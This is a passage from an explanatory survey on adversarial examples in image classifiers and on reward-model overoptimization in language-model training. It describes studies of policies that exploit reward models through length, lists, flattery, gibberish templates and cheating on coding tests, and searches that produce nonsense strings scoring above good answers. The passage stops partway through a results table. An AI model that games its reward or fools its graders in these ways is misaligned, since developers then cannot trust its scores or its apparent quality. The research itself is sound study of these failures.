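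Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A common version minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where x is the layer's activity, x′ is the reconstruction and zᵢ is the strength of dictionary entry i. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes heavy use of the dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an entry and try to name it. In language models, some entries correspond to recognizable characters.

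Gorton and Lewis applied this method to ResNet18 image classifiers with four levels of robustness. When an autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time, it reconstructed the activity of the more robust classifiers more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since crowded features should be harder to separate. Attacked images also activated more entries than ordinary images. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active entries rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack, but only to 128 under a weaker one. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between ordinary and attacked images.

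Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet18 to test whether its robustness would change as a result. Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of superposition. They could think of nothing besides reduced superposition that would lower the error, but a robust network that ignores fine detail might have less varied activity, which would be easier to reconstruct however the network arranged its features.

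A different measure gives a less tidy result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate an effective number of features,

F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is entry i's share of all the activity in the dictionary. Ten equally active entries count as ten features. If one entry has 91% of the activity and nine others have 1% each, the count is only about 1.6. When they trained networks against attacks, this number fell by up to 60% on harder tasks but rose on easy tasks if the network was large enough. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

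The two teams used different photographs and different autoencoders, which may explain some of the disagreement. Bereska and colleagues warn that a larger dictionary can split one feature into several, so it is unclear how far the autoencoder discovers features and how far it creates them. Still, their results are evidence against the idea that a network becomes robust by storing fewer features. Which features overlap may matter more than how many the network stores. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks also suggest this, since some were more robust than others with the same amount of superposition.

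Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the pattern of overlaps directly. They built a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and a network must pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input through a narrow layer. The correct class can be calculated from the input, so they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

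With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the overlaps predicted what they would look like. To push the answer from class j to class k, the best attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where each w is the direction that represents a class. Evidence for an unrelated class therefore changes whenever its direction happens to lean towards k or j. Attacks found by an ordinary search matched this prediction closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

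The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the classes appeared together in a strong pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. On this account, similar data can lead networks both to learn the same faint patterns and to confuse the same things.

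Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final answer. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to pass through two dimensions, and 0.16 when they had ten. The effect could also appear without the narrow layer, because a strong penalty on large weights could squeeze the network's activity into a few dimensions. As the penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

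Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The low correlations suggest that overlaps between the final classes explain little about attacks on networks with ample capacity. Overlaps among the many features in earlier layers could still matter, but testing this would require identifying those features reliably.

### Exploits whose parts have names

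With superposition, an exploit could lack a name even if every part of it has one. An engineer with access to the network could write down the attack on "antler" as a list: a little more "wheel", a little less "feather", and so on for 80 features. Each item would make sense, but the items would have nothing in common except that they overlap "antler" in this network. A viewer could not perceive changes this small, and nobody could predict the list without studying the network's weights.

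It is less clear that superposition explains why a network can learn to recognize real deer from altered pictures of cats labelled "deer". Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. But wheels are not part of a deer, so an alteration that activates a "wheel" feature would teach a new network about deer only if its features overlapped in a similar way to the original network's. Stevinson and colleagues show that such similarity can arise, but neither team tested whether it explains the result with mislabelled pictures.

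The hidden features could also be fragments of familiar ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to accidents of the dataset unrelated to the visible animal. To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the faint patterns had no connection with the visible ones, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

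On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23%. Networks trained with deterministic targets, which make visible features point to the wrong answer, scored 11% to 14%. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, where guessing scores about 11%, networks scored 24% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with deterministic targets.

This test depends on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, which Crawford and colleagues later gave reason to doubt. The networks may have recognized faint patterns that survived the rebuilding. But if copying the visible features of a deer also copies faint ones, that suggests the two go together. The evidence is suggestive at best, but it makes alien concepts seem less necessary as an explanation, because a familiar feature, such as a fragment of a dog's nose, may look like noise when a search algorithm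 adds it to a picture of a truck.

### Guessing what the machine saw

If the patterns come from familiar things, people might be able to recognize some of them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled a classifier and asked them to guess the classifier's label. Many were "fooling" images, which look like abstract designs or television static but are confidently classified by a network as something like a bagel or a robin. Others were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. In one experiment, people chose between the machine's label for an image and a random one, and picked the machine's 74% of the time.

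For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. When there were 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it. By this measure about 45% of blindfolded people would agree. Average agreement was much lower:

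| What people had to choose | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of eight static images to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| The wrong digit that the machine saw | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| The label for a photograph with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
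| The label for an object with a misleading texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Ten per cent agreement is still nearly five times the rate expected from guessing among 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few images produced much of this agreement. One that the classifier labelled a chain-link fence looked like one to people too. For many others, people seemed to use colour or curvature to eliminate unlikely labels. To test this, the researchers offered four labels that all suited the image, such as volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp for a glowing orange curve. Agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were random and 25% expected from guessing.

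The experiment probably understates what people can detect, because the wrong labels were chosen to look right to people, which was bound to lower agreement. But the network had picked "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 labels, including the other three, so it must have relied on something in the image that people didn't use. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static images. Agreement on these was at chance, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance.

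Zhou and Firestone had expected people to fail to decipher some adversarial images, such as a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. They suggested that the limits of human eyesight, or even of the screen, might explain this, since the change to the image can be too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. The failure would then be little evidence about human concepts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that some attacks succeed by changing an object's colour or turning it to an unusual angle, which everyone can see. A single procedure had also produced both images that people could decipher and images that they couldn't. In such cases, people may see the relevant feature but give it no weight when deciding what the object is.

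Zhou and Firestone add that a classifier has to choose a label, so it cannot indicate that something merely looks like a bagel. People can notice that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. Some fooling images may therefore result more from the lack of a label such as "none of these" than from strange features.

### Whether faint changes sway people

Most of those images had obvious alterations or were abstract to begin with. The faint changes that mislead ordinary classifiers need a more sensitive test. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that altered images could influence people who saw them very briefly. They designed the images with human vision in mind, adding a model of the retina to the networks under attack. In one condition neither available answer was correct, and people still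 leaned towards the class that the alteration favoured, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss of accuracy in the 2018 study at about 10%, with viewing times of 60 to 70 milliseconds.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given class. In one version, for example, they altered one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked in some trials which looked more like a cat and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would choose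 the same one both times, but people's choices changed with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted.

The effect was small. Each of the three experiments with this design had nearly 400 participants, and the maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 of the 256 brightness levels. Averaged over those sizes, people chose the predicted image about 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the smallest alterations in the omelette version, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If each either detected the pattern or guessed at random, people detected it in about 4% of trials and the network in about 70%.

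Lapses of attention would reduce the measured effect on people, while the forced choice increases it by making the original object irrelevant. People made relatively few errors when asked directly what a single altered picture showed, even with the largest changes. The alterations came from attacks on several networks at once, which should mostly exclude flaws peculiar to one network. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people share a weak sensitivity to patterns that many networks use, but not that people respond to every pattern a network can exploit.

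People found alterations from a transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network, an older design that applies small filters across the picture. The transformer's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, which suggests that people were partly responding to edges. But edge strength predicted individual choices only weakly (a correlation of 0.16), so people must also have been responding to something else.

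Alterations can affect people much more when they come from a network trained to resist attacks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), online participants sorted images into nine categories. Small alterations from an ordinary network hardly changed their answers. Alterations from an adversarially trained network, up to ten times the size of those used in its training, moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. Even these alterations were much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. People can therefore be very sensitive to modest changes in features they use, which suggests that poor eyesight only partly explains why they usually ignore the features of ordinary networks.

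### Useful artefacts

A pattern can predict the label without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner argues that the debate about adversarial examples has wrongly assumed that every pattern is either signal or noise. Engineers also speak of artefacts, which are by-products of how an instrument or method processes its input. Unlike noise, an artefact can reliably predict new cases. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates the sun's position and brightness, although the coloured discs were never in the sky.

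Buckner also gives the example of a Fourier series, which approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value there. Buckner also describes cycling through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably set off a visual migraine. The migraine's jagged shapes appeared nowhere else during that period, so they predicted the forest perfectly even though they were not part of it.

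Buckner does not conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Those contrasts are real, and a person who dismissed them as artefacts would misunderstand the birds' mating displays. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of lens flares in a *Star Trek* film, so for the audience they are part of the picture rather than artefacts.

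This complicates Quine's response to the riddle about green and grue. Quine trusted the human sense of similarity only as a starting point, and expected mature sciences to replace it with whatever categories their most successful theories used. If a network predicted protein shapes using patterns that no person could grasp, a follower of Quine would seem to have good reason to adopt those patterns. Buckner objects that predictive success alone cannot show whether a pattern is a property of proteins or an artefact of the network.

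The difference matters because an artefact supports predictions only while the process that creates it stays the same. Lens flares indicate the sun's position in photographs from one kind of camera, but may be absent or different in photographs from another. Whether we can safely expect a pattern to continue can therefore depend on the instrument as well as the pattern. A classifier can score highly on held-out photographs by using either kind of pattern.

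Buckner's argument needs some tightening. It treats "non-robust" as meaning incomprehensible to people, but some features that a small change can reverse are easy to describe. Processing a picture also cannot add information about its label, so if a feature predicts the labels of new photographs, those photographs must differ in some way that correlates with the label. The network may give that difference a misleading form, as a lens does with sunlight, or the artefact may have entered earlier, when someone took, compressed or shrank the photographs.

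To identify artefacts, Buckner recommends cataloguing the types of useful but inscrutable features and finding out which design choices produce each one. Researchers should also check whether different methods find the same feature. The evidence is mixed. The faint patterns carry over well between network designs, but Li and colleagues found that they carry over poorly between training methods. Robust features seem to be more widely shared. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on images rebuilt from the features of other networks. It scored 58.3% when the images came from another ordinary network and 79.9% when they came from one with slight adversarial training.

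Agreement between networks is weak evidence if they all learned from the same photographs, because they could all have picked up the same camera artefact. Human viewers are a better check because they did not learn to see from those photographs. The small but consistent bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in people counts against the view that all these patterns are artefacts of neural networks, though some of them could easily be.

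Buckner also proposes testing the patterns by intervening. Treating a migraine changes nothing in the forest, which shows that the jagged shapes were not part of the forest. This test is harder to apply to photographs, because changing a picture does not change the animal that caused it. Adding a faint deer pattern to a picture of a cat does not turn the cat into a deer, but neither does painting on antlers. A more informative experiment would change the animal, the lighting or the camera and see which change altered the pattern. Experiments on adversarial images have mostly changed only the pictures. Proteins allow a more direct test, because a chemist can alter the conditions in which they fold. Buckner suggests that if a network's inscrutable patterns helped researchers produce the folds they wanted, this would be strong evidence that the patterns were more than artefacts.

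## Language policies trained too hard against a reward model

Image classifiers mostly receive adversarial inputs when somebody constructs them, but reward models receive unfamiliar inputs during ordinary training, because the policy starts to write kinds of text that were rare in the human comparisons. If the reward model relies on a feature that predicted people's choices only in those comparisons, the policy can drift towards answers that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call overoptimization.

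### From comparisons to scores

To collect data for a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the choice depends on the difference between the answers' scores:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

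−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the answer that people chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This loss is large when the reward model confidently scores the rejected answer higher. It depends only on which answer won, so relying on a feature that goes with winning lowers the loss whether or not that feature was the reason for anyone's choice.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes, usually to maximize

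E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the policy before this training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where the sum covers all possible answers, and developers average the result over prompts. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If a policy that gave two answers equally often comes to give only one of them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers.

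In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

### An example with three answers

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller λ makes the differences between these factors more extreme.

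Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies this formula to three possible answers, whose chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their values on a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward is 0.6 times the chance of being acceptable plus 0.4 times the spurious feature, which gives 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The answer least likely to be acceptable therefore has the highest reward, by a small margin.

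Suppose the policy starts by giving these answers 60%, 39% and 1% of the time (Gans uses slightly different shares). The reward model would look excellent at this point. Among pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, it would put about 96% in the right order, because the worst answer seldom appears. Training then has the following effects:

| | Before training | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.002 |
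|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best answer | 60% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Share of the middling answer | 39% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Share of the worst answer | 1% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Average reward | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Average acceptability | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.61 | 4.6 |

Training removes the middling answer even under a fairly strong penalty, because that answer's reward is well below the other two. It replaces the best answer with the worst only under a much weaker penalty, because their rewards differ by only 0.02. As the penalty weakens, acceptability peaks at about 0.88 when λ is near 0.03 and is already falling at 0.01. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

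### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall in real text. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a dataset that grew to about 65,000 human comparisons. The method worked well at first. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to those written by the original posters. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

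Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the starting policy. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250. The policy summarized a man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a work computer followed much the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, the behaviour is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a swear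 word and a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

These patterns are easy to see and describe, but they would probably have been hard to predict. The description may also miss what the reward model responded to, because one can't tell from the samples alone whether the misspellings, the pleading or some less obvious regularity earned the high scores.

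### Measuring the rise and fall

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

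The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they turn into losses. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the first curve would peak at a divergence of 4 and return to its starting level at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger policy performed better at the start but overoptimized by about the same amount.

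Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, because random error in the proxy would not explain it. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing high-scoring answers would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy predicted. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a proxy might learn to reward length without limit.

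Their less expected finding was that the KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without it. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it makes sense, because the divergence measures how far a policy has moved and not whether the move was an improvement. In the three-answer example, dropping the middling answer and adopting the worst one both increase the divergence.

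The gold-model design probably understates the problem. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3-style networks, and if they all gave high scores to some odd pattern, the experiment would have counted it as real quality.

### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how these curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can be no more than roughly

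v · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)}),

where v is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful divergence and raises the maximum gain by about 41%.

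Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

This gives developers a better idea of when to stop for a given amount of data, which the 2022 formulas did not. It is less informative about what happens if they continue. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside it, and in the theory true reward levels off when the information runs out. A real reward model extrapolates from features, and bad extrapolation can make the policy worse than it was at the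 start. The experiments used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the same sampled answers. Both methods can only choose among answers the starting policy already writes, so neither could have produced the kind of text seen in 2020.

### Reward models that agree until training begins

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons, pass the same test and still rely on different features. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how often this matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which sample of a large text collection they were trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models at each size.

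The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones matched human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. After reinforcement learning, the models disagreed more about the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more than models that did not.

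This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers and medical systems. It appeared here even though the models all learned from samples of the same human text and were then trained on the same human judgements. Chance differences in pretraining still affected which answers they favoured. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, but the disagreement did not disappear as size increased.

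If reward models make different errors, averaging several should cancel some of them, and it did. In one test on summaries, a larger reward model scored the trained system's output above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected the output. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds.

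Averaging several reward models could not remove the errors they all shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, far above the share in the human comparisons. Summaries from a policy trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with less information has fewer chances to be wrong. Every reward model in the averaged group rewarded these changes. Image classifiers show a similar pattern, in which some attacks fool many networks and others exploit a flaw in just one.

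### Exploits with names and exploits without

Most reported exploits are easy to name. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that become repetitive or too cautious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, emojis and certain short sequences of words. Flattery is another example, since people may prefer answers that agree with them and a reward model can learn this from their choices. So is cheating on coding tasks, where the reward usually comes from automatic tests.

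An exploit that people can name may still be hard to predict. Length was fairly predictable, because people in these studies tended to choose slightly longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found that their larger reward model favored improvements that shortened a summary only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The lists were more surprising, because they appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so counting them would not have revealed a problem.

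The overoptimized summaries of 2020 are harder to classify. People can describe the template after seeing it, but "pls halp" describes the output and perhaps not the feature. The word sequences that Huang and colleagues mention are hard to classify for a similar reason, because someone could list every rewarded sequence without finding anything they have in common.

The published list of exploits is also biased towards those with names. Eisenstein and colleagues picked their five examples by hand and then measured each one, for instance by searching for the layout of a list. An exploit that nobody could describe would have been hard to find this way. Miao and colleagues' method depends less on description. It measures how far an answer lies from ordinary answers in the internal space of a specially trained reward model, and flags the outliers. This could in principle catch an exploit without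 a name, but they checked it against cases that the language model GPT-4 had identified as exploits, so it is less clear how well it works on cases GPT-4 would miss.

Ordinary training usually seems to find exploits that people can name before it finds those they can't. The closest thing to a test of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell under these methods too. The researchers also measured how well an answer's length predicted the reward implied by the policy's changed probabilities. Length predicted it best in small models and in policies that had moved only a little from their starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy relies on simple features when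 it has limited capacity or must stay close to its starting point. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization, so other features must also have contributed, but the experiment did not identify them. It also compared separate training runs and did not track the order in which one policy learned different exploits.

The formula for the best policy suggests why simple exploits would come first. An answer that starts out a trillion times less likely than a normal one needs a reward advantage of about 27.6λ to become equally common. In practice the obstacle is greater, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. A typical chat model already writes some long answers and lists, so training can favour them immediately, but it almost never writes "postponees".

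Reinforcement learning can still reach such text gradually, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Best-of-n sampling always draws from the original policy, so it would need roughly 10^109 candidates per prompt to reach a divergence of 250. A policy trained with a strong penalty or stopped early will therefore tend to show exploits that people can name, even if its reward model gives higher scores to gibberish that only a deliberate search would find.

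## Gibberish that reward models score above good answers

Ordinary training rarely reaches the answers that a reward model scores highest, but researchers can search for them directly. One search tried every possible one-token answer to a question, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly words such as "love" and "freedom". Another used reinforcement learning to explore long strings of nonsense and found many that scored far above good answers.

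### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Nine of the ten reward models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. The tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model.

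In eight of the ten models, the highest-scoring token was some form of "love", usually in capitals. In the other two, it was "LIFE" and "freedom". Some junk tokens also scored high. In one Llama model, an end-of-text marker ranked second and the programming term "InterruptedException" was in the top twenty.

The rankings could differ greatly even between two models from the same developer. The top answers of the Gemma version included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama version favoured "freedom", "imagination" and "opportunity". The lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma version, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama version. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect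 that these words appeared mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used data on about 1.8 million choices among 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They reworded the question to allow longer answers and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and people, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means a model agreed with people on about 65% of pairs and with another model on about 78%.

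Some of the gap between models and people probably comes from how the comparison was made. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures of the items. Their favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked about 320th on average, while five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Neither answer is obviously wrong. But "Black people" ranked about 200th among the visitors and about 6,600th among the models, a difference that is harder to attribute to the wording of a question.

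### Traces of the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked the ten models 54 versions of the question and analysed the scores with word lists from psychology. When the question was positive, reward models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words differed in the same way, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

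The team then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 comparisons from a second collection, the gap mostly disappeared. But a published pair of reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The method used to train that pair is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the bias too.

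Eisenstein and colleagues showed that a different random seed in pretraining can change which answer a reward model ranks first. The differences between Llama and Gemma are more regular and can be described in ordinary words. This is some evidence that reward models take many of their features from pretraining, and that many of these are familiar. However, testing one-word answers cannot reveal patterns that depend on combinations of tokens.

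### Longer strings found by swapping tokens

Scoring every long answer is impossible because even the Llama vocabulary allows more than 10^10,000 strings of 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, the 2025 study therefore used Greedy Coordinate Gradient. This method starts from a fixed string, such as a row of x's, and uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which single-token swaps would raise the score. It tries some of these swaps, makes one, and repeats. The string's length never changes, and the search can get stuck on a string that scores higher than those one swap away, even if other strings would score higher still.

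Christian and colleagues applied this method to the small Gemma reward model. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", one of the highest-scoring strings ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another included congratulations to the reader and a wish for "bespoke bliss". The strings were ungrammatical but warm in tone and more or less on topic. A high-scoring answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" was also oddly cheerful and included the sentence "This famous response WINS!" The lowest-scoring strings were mostly fragments of code.

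Some of what raised these scores is easy to name. The best single token, "LOVE", scored about 4.6. When the search put asterisks on either side of it, which is how chat models mark bold type, the score rose to about 9.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that about 99% of people would choose the version with asterisks. Anyone who knew that reward models favour formatting might have predicted the increase, though perhaps not its size.

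### Searching outside natural language

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer and less restricted search, which gave stranger results. Language models almost never write nonsense, so training has little of it to reinforce. The researchers therefore put a fixed conversion table between the policy and the reward model. The policy writes an ordinary answer, the table swaps each token for an unrelated one, and the reward model scores the result. Training then makes the policy more likely to write answers that score well after conversion.

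The experiments used two kinds of table to swap tokens. The first relied on the same number standing for different tokens in different vocabularies. A Qwen model wrote the answer, and a program looked up its token numbers in Llama's vocabulary. The second table was a random shuffle of a single vocabulary. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations and no KL penalty.

The main target was a Llama reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a Qwen reward model from the same series, for which Llama wrote the answers that used the first kind of table. They tested each attack on 100 new prompts with eight responses per prompt, and counted how many responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

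| Text | Average score, Llama reward model | Share above GPT-5 | Average score, Qwen reward model | Share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
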